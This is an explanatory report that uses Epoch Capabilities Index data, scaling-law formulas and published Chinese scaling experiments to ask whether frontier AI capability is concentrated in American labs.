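# Is frontier AI capability concentrated in Western labs? Evidence from models built in other countries

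## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier AI models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. American companies have built nearly all of them. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single measure of general capability, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model that reached the top of the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American. In later data, which run to August 2026, every new record came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

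This pattern is a little puzzling. Developers have improved their models largely by using more computation, and the relation between computation and performance is regular enough that researchers fit curves to it. That relation doesn't depend on where the chips are, so a company in Beijing or Paris with enough chips and competent engineers should see much the same gains as one in San Francisco. Such companies may be getting those gains and trail only because they have fewer chips or started later. If they aren't, American companies may have methods that nobody else can reproduce, or the gains they report may owe less to scaling than people assume.

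### How developers train a model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function arranged in layers of simple connected units. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Most of these are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects the next. Before training, the weights are random and the output is gibberish. During training, software gives the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The finished weights are, for practical purposes, the model. They are stored in files, and anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

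Pretraining is the first and usually broadest stage. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, it takes weeks or months, billions or trillions of examples, and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model" that is good at continuing text but not yet very useful as an assistant. The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) illustrates this with two versions of one small model, both given the message "I'm feeling overwhelmed with work. What should I do?" The base version treats the message as text to continue, because nothing in its training marked the message as one side of a conversation.

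Post-training is the later training that turns the base model into a useful assistant or agent. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and programming, from a program that checks the answer. Training with program-checked answers produced the "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer.

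The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). They can do thousands of simple calculations at the same time, and neural networks consist almost entirely of such calculations. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

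Scaling means improving a model by using more computation, parameters or data. The computation needed for pretraining grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of data. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning and the computation a model uses while answering. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains during 2025 came increasingly from post-training and from using more computation while answering. Two companies that announce a "scaled-up" model may therefore have scaled different things, which makes their results harder to compare.

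Performance depends on algorithmic efficiency as well as compute. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. In Epoch AI's table, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, scores about 137 on the ECI and was trained with an estimated 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The original GPT-4 scores about 126 and used six times as much compute. The models are two years apart, so the comparison mostly shows how fast methods improved everywhere. It also shows that a developer can build a much better model than GPT-4 with less compute than GPT-4 needed.

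Another way to save compute is distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". Some researchers have built strong models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since it needs a better model to start from, but that it can spread abilities even from a model whose weights are secret. Both points matter when comparing countries, because a distilled model's score partly reflects another developer's scaling.

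### The developers

The main American developers are OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (currently the Muse Spark series) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). xAI merged with the rocket company SpaceX early in 2026 and took the name SpaceXAI that July, as Moon (2026) reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*.

The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. DeepSeek's R1 model shook stock markets in January 2025. Moonshot is a Beijing start-up whose Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models in July 2026, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Alibaba makes the Qwen models and Z.ai makes the GLM models. All four work under US-led restrictions on the most advanced chips and the machines that make them.

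There are fewer competitors elsewhere. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* lists Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Preferred Networks, Sakana AI and Rakuten in Japan, Naver in South Korea, and the Falcon models of the United Arab Emirates. Several of these developers focus on a national language or on business customers who want to keep their data in-house, rather than trying to build the world's most capable model.

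The table gives each large developer's best score in the data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026.

| Developer | Country | Best ECI score | Model and release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | 162.5 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| OpenAI | US | 161.7 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 2026 |
| Moonshot | China | 157.3 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | 157.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, August 2026 |
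| Alibaba | China | 156.4 | Qwen 3.8 Max, August 2026 |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | US | 156.2 | Grok 4.6, August 2026 |
| DeepSeek | China | 155.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August 2026 |
| Meta | US | 155.2 | Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 |
| Z.ai | China | 152.0 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 |
| Mistral | France | 142.5 | Mistral Medium 3.5, April 2026 |

"Western" is a loose label for the companies at the very top, of which there are only three. Mistral is Western by any definition, but its best model scored almost ten points below the best from Z.ai, the lowest-scoring of the four Chinese companies. Google DeepMind has a partial claim to be British, and Epoch AI lists it under both Britain and the United States. Otherwise "Western" in this debate means American, and even that is too broad. Neither xAI nor Meta has set a record in Epoch AI's series, which begins with GPT-4, and their best scores are level with Moonshot's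 within the margin of error. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the GPUs, scored 143.1 with its best model.

A model's openness is also distinct from its developer's nationality. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps them and sells access to the outputs. People often use "open" and "Chinese" interchangeably because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Alibaba withheld those of Qwen3-Max a month later. How far open-weight models trail closed ones is therefore only a rough guide to how far China trails the United States.

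### Points and months

Most of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark loses much of its value if its questions leak into training data, by accident or on purpose. A held-out test avoids this by keeping its questions private. Two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), run their own tests. The ECI summarizes many benchmarks and shares their weaknesses. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, a score of 150.

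The gap between two countries' best models can be measured in points or in months, and the two measures can give different results. Suppose country A's best model scores 100 in January, 110 in July and 130 the following January, while country B's best model scores 100 in July and 110 the following January. In July, B is ten points behind A, and six months behind because A reached 100 in January. By the following January, B is twenty points behind but still six months behind, because A reached 110 in July. It would be correct to say either that the gap in points has doubled or that the gap in months has not changed.

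The lag is the time between the first frontier model reaching a score and a follower's model reaching the same score. A jump is a gain from one model to the next that is clearly larger than the existing trend predicts. In the example, A has just made a jump. B's six-month lag measures only past progress, so it doesn't show whether B can do the same. That becomes clear only in the next July. If B then scores 130, it has reproduced the jump on schedule. If it scores 118, its lag has begun to grow, and the six-month figure made B look closer to A than it was.

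A gap in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) converts only roughly into a gap in months. Epoch AI found that in 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. But the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Part of the difference arises because the frontier moves in steps. A follower that scores 151 is counted as having caught up with the first model to score at least 151, even if that model scored 153. The measured lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates that include a lag of six to seven months in hacking ability.

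Percentages are harder still to interpret. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. Without knowing how quickly scores on that scale rise, a reader cannot tell whether 2.7% represents a few weeks of progress or a year of it.

### What "concentrated in Western labs" could mean

The phrase runs together three claims:

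- The best model in the world is American.
- Large jumps in capability happen only at American companies.
- Only those companies could have produced the jumps.

The best model is American on every date in Epoch AI's data. A Chinese or French model at the top of a broad index, or ahead on a wide range of held-out tests, would refute that claim for that date, but first place on one test would not. Kimi K3 beat the leading models of Anthropic and OpenAI in front-end coding on the comparison site Arena, as Axios reported, while the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third overall. By September it was ninth, according to ABC News. High rankings do not last long. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, but Epoch AI found that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. These rankings also leave out models that companies use internally and never release. Being ahead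 also proves little about scaling, since a lab in second place can be improving its models as fast as the leader.

The claim about jumps concerns how much each release improves on earlier ones. A long run of Chinese releases that each improved no faster than the trend, while American models repeatedly beat it, would support the claim. One well-measured jump outside the United States would count heavily against it, and Kimi K3 may be such a jump. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4, and *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calls it "a noticeable jump" over earlier Chinese flagships. On the ECI it scored about six points above Moonshot's previous best, which was three months old. An American model had already passed that level in March, so K3 did not take the lead. That matters much less to whether scaling works outside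 the United States, because Moonshot still had to train the model.

The claim that only American companies *could* produce such gains is much stronger and much harder to test, because it concerns what other developers would achieve with the same resources, which nobody has given them. A foreign developer that scaled up with comparable chips, data and time and got clearly less for it would support the claim. Strong evidence against it would be a developer that matched the American gain per unit of compute without training on American models' outputs. Most of the examples cited in public fit neither description. Anyone who believes in scaling would expect a company with a fraction of the chips to build a weaker model, and that result doesn't show what the company would do with more. A strong Chinese model is ambiguous evidence against the claim if its developer may have distilled an American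 one, as Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of doing.

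## What scaling theory predicts, and what missing jumps would imply

The causes of capability gains determine whether a developer in Beijing or Paris should expect the same gains as one in San Francisco. For pretraining, researchers have a fairly precise account of those causes in scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of training hundreds of models of different sizes.

### The formulas

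A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its loss measures how bad the predictions are. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large body of text. Some researchers report perplexity instead, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 is a perplexity of about 7, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens.

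Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power law when a developer adds parameters, data or compute, provided the other two aren't in short supply. For parameters the law is

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. The exponent for compute is 0.050, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

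Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that treats parameters and data together:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

- L is the loss at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of tokens in the training data.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The fitted value was 1.69.
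- A and α set how much loss a limited model size adds, and how fast that part shrinks as the model grows (406.4 and 0.34).
- B and β do the same for a limited amount of data (410.7 and 0.28).

Training compute, C, is approximately 6 × N × D.

Two DeepMind models illustrate the formula. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, so it needed about as much compute. The formula gives 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99 for Gopher and 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 = 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference, Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. Developers had been making their models too large for the amount of data, partly because Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any extra compute into size.

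The formula also predicts that a developer who uses ten times as much compute, and divides it well between parameters and data, will remove about 30% of the loss above E.

The formula has no term for the developer or its country, and the details of the network matter little. Kaplan and colleagues changed the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40, with the number of parameters fixed, and the loss moved by only a few percent. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their work on a different collection of web pages and on computer code, and both times found that a developer should increase parameters and data in nearly equal proportion. Two competent teams with the same compute, data and methods should therefore end up with nearly the same loss.

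### What the formulas leave open

Scaling laws are curves fitted to experiments, and no deeper theory guarantees that they hold far outside the range of the data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested how well Hoffmann's formula predicts large training runs from small ones, and found that its predictions became less accurate as the difference in compute between the two grew.

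The constants also depend on the data, the training method and even the choice of experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate Hoffmann's fit, got an A of 482, compared with 406.4 in the original, and its constants as a whole differed from the originals by far more than chance would explain. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) compares two estimates of the best model size for Gopher's compute budget: 40 billion parameters by one method on one dataset, and 73 billion by a different method on a different dataset. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), the fitted A for models trained on Wikipedia is about 239 or about 4.3 million, depending on which combinations of size and data the small runs covered. It is therefore safer to compare two developers by the losses or scores they reach with a given amount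 of compute than by their published constants.

The constants in the scaling law can also differ between developers, mainly because their data differs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of the public datasets and public training recipes of 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 12, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used only 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the proportions may differ at the frontier. Still, a company with unusually good private data could get much more from its compute than a scaling law fitted to models trained on public data would predict.

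The other gap is between loss and useful ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after the stage that the formulas describe. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, shares this reservation about loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but notes that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The claim that scaling "works the same everywhere" is thus well supported for pretraining but more of an extrapolation for later stages.

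Smooth scaling curves are consistent with jumps in capability, because developers train flagship models only occasionally, and a large increase in compute from one to the next appears as a single large gain. A new method can have the same effect. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score rose by about 6 points a year before reasoning models and has risen by 14 a year since. If the theory is right, any other developer that makes the same increase in compute, or adopts the same method, should see a similar gain.

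### The lag that a compute deficit produces

To turn a shortage of compute into an expected delay, one needs a link between compute and ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide one. They took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and fitted a capability number to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark, such that a model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability. The ECI is a rescaled version of this measure. They then assumed that

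capability = k × ln(C) + b

where C is training compute, k is the gain from each *e*-fold increase in compute, and b reflects the quality of the developer's methods. To estimate k they used three generations of Meta's Llama models. Within a generation, the models share data and methods and differ in scale. The average k was 0.168.

Capability at the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year. Better methods alone accounted for about 0.30 of this, equivalent to multiplying compute by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about six, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell roughly sixfold a year. This estimate is very uncertain. Results from the three generations of Llama ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold one.

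Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by such gains in efficiency. On Ho and colleagues' central figures, a rise of 0.55 units a year means the leaders' effective compute grew about 26-fold a year (*e*^(0.55/0.168)). For an example, a round factor of 20 is close enough.

Suppose that the leader's effective compute grows by a factor g each year, and that a follower always has 1/r as much. The follower now has what the leader had T years ago, when the leader's effective compute was smaller by a factor of g^T. So g^T = r, and

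T = ln(r) / ln(g)

With a tenfold deficit and twentyfold yearly growth, the lag is T = 2.30 / 3.00 = 0.77 years, or about nine months. At 14 ECI points a year, this lag corresponds to a gap of about 11 points. The table gives the lag in months for other values.

| Compute deficit (r) | 5-fold yearly growth | 10-fold | 20-fold | 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5-fold | 12 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
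| 10-fold | 17 | 12 | 9 | 7 |
| 30-fold | 25 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| 100-fold | 34 | 24 | 18 | 14 |

The lag grows with the logarithm of the deficit, so a hundredfold deficit produces only twice the lag of a tenfold one. Faster progress shortens the lag in months, because the leader passed the follower's current level more recently. The columns for 5-fold and 10-fold growth probably overstate the lag. If the frontier's rise is held at its measured 0.55 units a year and only k varies, from 0.12 to 0.20 as in the Llama models, a tenfold deficit produces a lag of six to ten months.

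The r in the formula is a ratio of *effective* compute, so it includes any difference in methods. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and twice its efficiency has a fivefold deficit and a lag of about six months. With half the leader's efficiency, the follower has a twentyfold deficit and a lag of a year.

As long as the deficit stays the same, the follower's jumps should be as large as the leader's but come later, so a jump counts as missing only after the expected lag has passed. If the deficit widens, the follower's jumps will be smaller on average, even though scaling still works for it. For example, if the leader's effective compute grows twentyfold a year and the follower's grows tenfold, each year the follower makes ln(10)/ln(20), or 77%, of the leader's progress and falls almost three months further behind.

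The real lag could be longer if some methods save more compute in large training runs than in small ones. A company with few chips would then gain less from a discovery, even if it read all the details in a published paper. The formula leaves this out because it treats a better method as equally useful at every scale. Ho and colleagues mention the possibility but didn't have enough data to test it.

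### Why jumps might be missing elsewhere

The simplest explanation for a missing jump is a shortage of compute. If that is the only cause, the jump should arrive after roughly the delay the formula gives. Models trained with similar compute at around the same time should score about the same wherever they were built, and a developer that obtains many more chips should catch up. American companies with few chips should also lag.

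Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, to estimate how much of each score came from training compute, the general progress of the field, and the particular developer. Compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. Between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top score rose from 30% to 85% while training compute grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, which was more than enough to account for the whole gain. However, the data end in March 2025 and leave out reasoning models, so they provide little evidence about jumps that come from reinforcement learning. The compute figures for the largest closed models are also outside estimates, though compute remained the main factor when the researchers removed those models.

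Unpublished know-how would challenge the idea of general scaling more than any other explanation for a missing jump. If it is the cause, a follower with equal compute will still score lower, and the gap will shrink when people change jobs, publish the method or rediscover it. Other American companies that don't know the method should lack the jump too.

Companies behave as if they have such secrets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of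 the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. If so, methods may matter more now than they did in the data of Mertens and colleagues.

Those data do show large differences between developers, but not ones that follow national lines neatly. The estimates imply that China's 01.AI got more than twenty times as much from its compute as small developers did, OpenAI about ten times as much, Alibaba's Qwen team about seven times, and DeepSeek about twice. Some of this is noise. The estimate for OpenAI is so imprecise that it could be zero, and its advantage over Qwen grows from about 1.5-fold to 24-fold when only the larger models are counted. Its advantage over DeepSeek is steadier, at four- to fivefold. By the lag formula, with twentyfold yearly growth, that would be a lead of about six months. Mertens and colleagues also count the use of a better "teacher"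 model as part of a developer's secret sauce, so an efficient developer need not have discovered anything itself. Even among models from the *same* developer, efficiency varied by a factor of 41 between the 10th and 90th percentiles.

One leading American company has also made a jump well before another. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread to which the blogger still adds, separated the ECI trend by company. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same boost from large-scale reinforcement learning, at different times. A comparison of the two in early 2025 could therefore have wrongly suggested that Anthropic was unable to reproduce OpenAI's jump.

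The leaders' jump may also be partly an illusion. Developers can train on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, or let a model use far more computation on each question, which raises scores faster than general ability. If so, the leaders' gains should shrink on private questions and in unfamiliar settings, and the followers should be closer there than on famous benchmarks. Consistent with this, Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures of capability and found one in all but WeirdML, a set of programming problems on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on such conditions.

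Inflated scores can hardly explain everything, however. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the losses of OpenAI's models on a private sample of the company's own code. Since February 2026, the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as in the preceding years, and this measurement does not use benchmark scores. OpenAI chose the sample, though, and newer models may have had more training on similar code. The loss data provide no such support for the earlier jump from GPT-4o to o3, because loss barely changed between them.

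Release dates can also create or hide jumps. A company outside the United States may have a stronger model that it hasn't released, or may lack the chips to offer it to the public. An American company may put several years of improvements into one model, while a competitor releases similar improvements gradually and never seems to jump. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives as the default explanation of OpenAI's falling loss that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research and spare compute at once. Gw doesn't claim to have proved this. If delays are the cause, companies' total progress over two or three years should be much more similar than their progress from one model to the next. A withheld model should show an unusually large gain when it comes out, and a leader that has used up its backlog should slow down.

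Finally, the missing jumps may be due to chance. Each developer releases few flagship models, and their scores scatter around the trend. Epoch AI's 90% range for a record-setting model on 9 June 2026 ran from 159 to 167, around a trend value of 162, so a model had to beat the trend by about five points, or more than four months of progress, to exceed it. If one flagship release in five were a jump in every country, a given developer would still have a 41% chance of making no jump in its next four releases, and an 11% chance of making none in ten. Jumps found by searching through past data may also be due to chance. When Ho and colleagues tested their method of detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it detected one 38% of the time. If chance is the cause, the difference between countries should fade as releases accumulate, and it shouldn't always favour the same side.

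### When jumps do appear elsewhere

A large gain by a developer outside the United States would be just as ambiguous. The developer may have scaled up independently, distilled an American model, or trained for the benchmarks, and we would expect different things in each case.

| | Independent scaling | Distillation | Training for the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Possible before any American model reaches the level | After the teacher model becomes available | After the benchmark becomes popular |
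| Training compute | Rises, unless methods improve a lot | May rise very little | May rise very little |
| New private tests | The gain remains | The gain remains on tasks like those copied and is weaker elsewhere | Most of the gain disappears |
| Loss of the base model on private text | Falls | Changes little if the copying happened only in post-training | Barely changes |
| Loss of access to American models | Little effect | Progress slows | Little effect |

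A developer can do all three with one model. Distillation is especially hard to separate out, because companies often don't disclose it and can also distill their own models. Ho and colleagues think OpenAI may have partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5. They left distilled models out of their main estimate because distillation can distort the relation between a model's training compute and its capability. Since it is often unclear which models are distilled, they also ran the analysis with distilled models included. This added one Chinese family, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose k of 0.15 lies within the range of the Llama models. Larger Qwen models therefore gained about as much from extra compute as larger Llama models did, as general scaling predicts, although distillation may have affected the result.

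If developers in several countries published their models' losses on the same private text, anyone could see whether a jump in scores came with a jump in pretraining. Gains from reinforcement learning would still need private tests. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers, mainly for the sake of safety standards, and publishes OpenAI's own figures as a start. He acknowledges that the figures give competitors more information about where OpenAI stands.

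### How much one missing jump should count

Bayes' rule offers a way to judge how much a single missing jump should change someone's mind. All the numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a person is 90% confident (odds of 9 to 1) that scaling works in general, meaning that any competent developer with enough compute can reproduce the leaders' gains. The alternative is that the gains depend on something peculiar to the leaders, such as a lasting secret or inflated scores.

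Suppose someone is 90% confident that scaling works in general. An American company then makes a jump, and a Chinese developer fails to match it within six months. This failure might happen 60% of the time if scaling works in general, given fewer chips, delays and bad luck, and 90% of the time if it doesn't. The failure is therefore 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely if scaling doesn't work in general. Dividing the original odds of 9 to 1 by 1.5 gives 6 to 1, so the person's confidence should fall to about 86%.

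A missing jump would matter much more in a better-controlled case. Suppose the developer had as much compute as the leader, the expected lag had passed, and private tests had confirmed that the leader's jump was real. If general scaling holds, the chance of a missing jump might then be only 15%. A missing jump would be six times as likely under the alternative, so confidence in general scaling should fall from 90% to 60%.

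Three independent failures of the first kind, each weak evidence, would lower confidence only to about 73%. The drop would be smaller if all three developers were short of chips because of the same export restrictions, since the second and third failures would then add little evidence to the first.

A successful jump can be stronger evidence than a failure. With the same starting numbers, the developer has a 40% chance of matching the leader within six months if scaling works in general, and a 10% chance if it doesn't. A match would raise confidence that scaling works in general from 90% to about 97%. If the developer could have matched the leader through distillation, the 10% chance might instead be 30%, and confidence should rise only to about 92%.

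## Scaling experiments published by developers in different countries

In a scaling experiment, a developer trains a series of models that differ mainly in compute and checks whether the results lie on a smooth curve. The best-known is arguably British, since Hoffmann and colleagues worked at DeepMind in London. Chinese developers have since published several.

### Pretraining

In January 2024 DeepSeek, then little known, released a detailed study called *DeepSeek LLM*. Its researchers chose eight compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At each budget they trained about ten models, with different splits between model size and data. The best splits followed two formulas:

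M = 0.1715 × C^0.5243

D = 5.8316 × C^0.4757

As before, C is training compute and D is the number of training tokens. M is the model's size, measured as the computation it performs per token.

With ten times the compute, the best model is about 3.3 times as large and trains on 3.0 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues had also found a nearly equal split between model size and data.

DeepSeek then extended the loss curve of its small models to predict the loss of two large ones, with 7 billion and 67 billion parameters. Both models' losses were close to the predictions. The larger model needed roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, more than 1,000 times as much as any of the small runs. OpenAI had described a similar forecast a year earlier in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), predicting GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. By early 2024, a Chinese company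 could also estimate roughly how good an expensive model would be before paying to train it, which is perhaps the most useful thing a scaling law allows.

The constants were less stable than the form of the law. DeepSeek repeated the fit on three datasets, and the exponent for model size was 0.450 on an early version of its own data, 0.524 on an improved version and 0.578 on a small, carefully filtered public collection. DeepSeek explained that with better data, a developer should put more of any extra compute into model size. Since the best allocation varied this much within one company, it is not surprising to find differences between companies in different countries.

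Moonshot has used scaling experiments mostly to choose between methods. Early in 2025 it tested Muon, an optimizer that Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States had introduced a few months before. An optimizer adjusts a model's weights based on its errors. Pandaily's *Kimi Open Source Moonlight* reports that Muon was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW, the usual choice. Moonshot then used Muon to train Moonlight, a model with 2.24 billion active parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens.

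Moonshot's K2 is a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token, so it can have a huge number of parameters without needing much more computation. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes experiments that kept the number of active experts at eight and varied the total. The paper calls the ratio of total to active experts sparsity. According to the fitted curves, a model with a sparsity of 48 needs 41% less compute to reach a loss of 1.5 than a model with a sparsity of 8, 28% less than one with 16, and 13% less than one with 32. Moonshot chose 48 for K2 because the gains were shrinking and more experts complicate the hardware set-up.

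K2 had 32.6 billion active parameters and trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 40 times as much as Moonlight. Moonshot's small runs hadn't fully prepared it for training at this scale. In a trial with 9 billion active parameters, the attention scores, which set how strongly each token draws on earlier ones, quickly rose above 1,000, high enough to make training unstable or ruin it. Moonshot's researchers added a rule that shrinks the relevant weights whenever a score exceeds 100. During K2's training, the scores hit this limit at first, then settled below it after about 30% of the run, and the loss fell without spikes. A competitor that knew the scaling law but not a remedy like this might have used the same compute and got a worse model.

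The choice of training text also affects performance. Moonshot trained an early version of K2 further on factual text in three ways, each amounting to ten passes over the material, and tested it on SimpleQA, which measures factual knowledge. The model answered 23.8% of questions correctly after ten passes over the original text, 27.4% after ten passes over one reworded version, and 28.9% after one pass over each of ten different rewordings. The amount of training was about the same in all three cases, so the five-point difference between the first and last results came from the text.

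*Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the model, puts its combined efficiency gain over K2 at about 2.5-fold. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, the figure refers to how much a model improves for a given amount of compute. One contributor was a design that lets each layer of the network draw selectively on earlier layers, which matched the standard design with 20% less compute. K3 also has 3.2 times as many active parameters as K2, so each token of training took about 3.2 times as much computation. Together with the efficiency gain, this gave K3's pretraining about eight times the effective compute of K2's for the same amount of text.

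The two models are a year apart, and Moonshot's 2.5-fold figure is lower than Ho and colleagues' rough estimate of sixfold a year for the whole field. Their estimate is based on finished models, so it also reflects better post-training, whereas Moonshot's figure seems to describe pretraining. The difference therefore doesn't show that Moonshot is improving its methods more slowly than its American competitors.

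Moonshot evidently expects scaling up pretraining to keep improving models. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the company argues that developers of open-weight models have quickly scaled reinforcement learning and computation at the time of use, but have barely scaled pretraining, with most models remaining at around a trillion parameters. Unless that changes, it expects the gap to the best closed models to widen. DeepSeek instead concentrated on processing long inputs more efficiently with V4 Pro, which has less than half as many active parameters as K3.

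Alibaba publishes its Qwen models in many sizes, so others can measure how performance changes with size. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) did this with a new test of expert knowledge. Among the Qwen3 models that use all their parameters for every token, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by about 7.6 points. For the later Qwen3.5 models, the gain was about 14.8 points. Better pretraining data and methods could explain the larger gain, though differences in post-training may also have contributed.

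*Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* also reports a slight levelling off at the top, where the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 43.0% and the next largest 38.9%. The larger model has 3.3 times as many total parameters but only 1.7 times as many active ones, so the gain is about 8 points per tenfold increase in total parameters, or 18 points per tenfold increase in active ones. The levelling off compared with the smaller Qwen3.5 models disappears when size is measured in active parameters.

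### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning has no scaling law as well established as those for pretraining, so the evidence consists mostly of training curves, which plot a model's score as training proceeds. The best-known Chinese curve is DeepSeek-R1-Zero's, published in January 2025. DeepSeek started with the DeepSeek-V3 base model and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. The model wrote several answers to each mathematics or programming problem, a program checked them, and training reinforced the answers that did better than the others in the group. Over thousands of training steps, accuracy on the AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. An early version of OpenAI's o1 had scored 74.4%.

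The curve's horizontal axis shows training steps, which are a poor measure of compute. R1-Zero's answers grew from a few hundred tokens to around ten thousand during training, so a late step used far more compute than an early one. DeepSeek later reported that the whole run took about 101,000 GPU hours, around 4% of what it had used to pretrain V3, so there was plenty of room to scale up.

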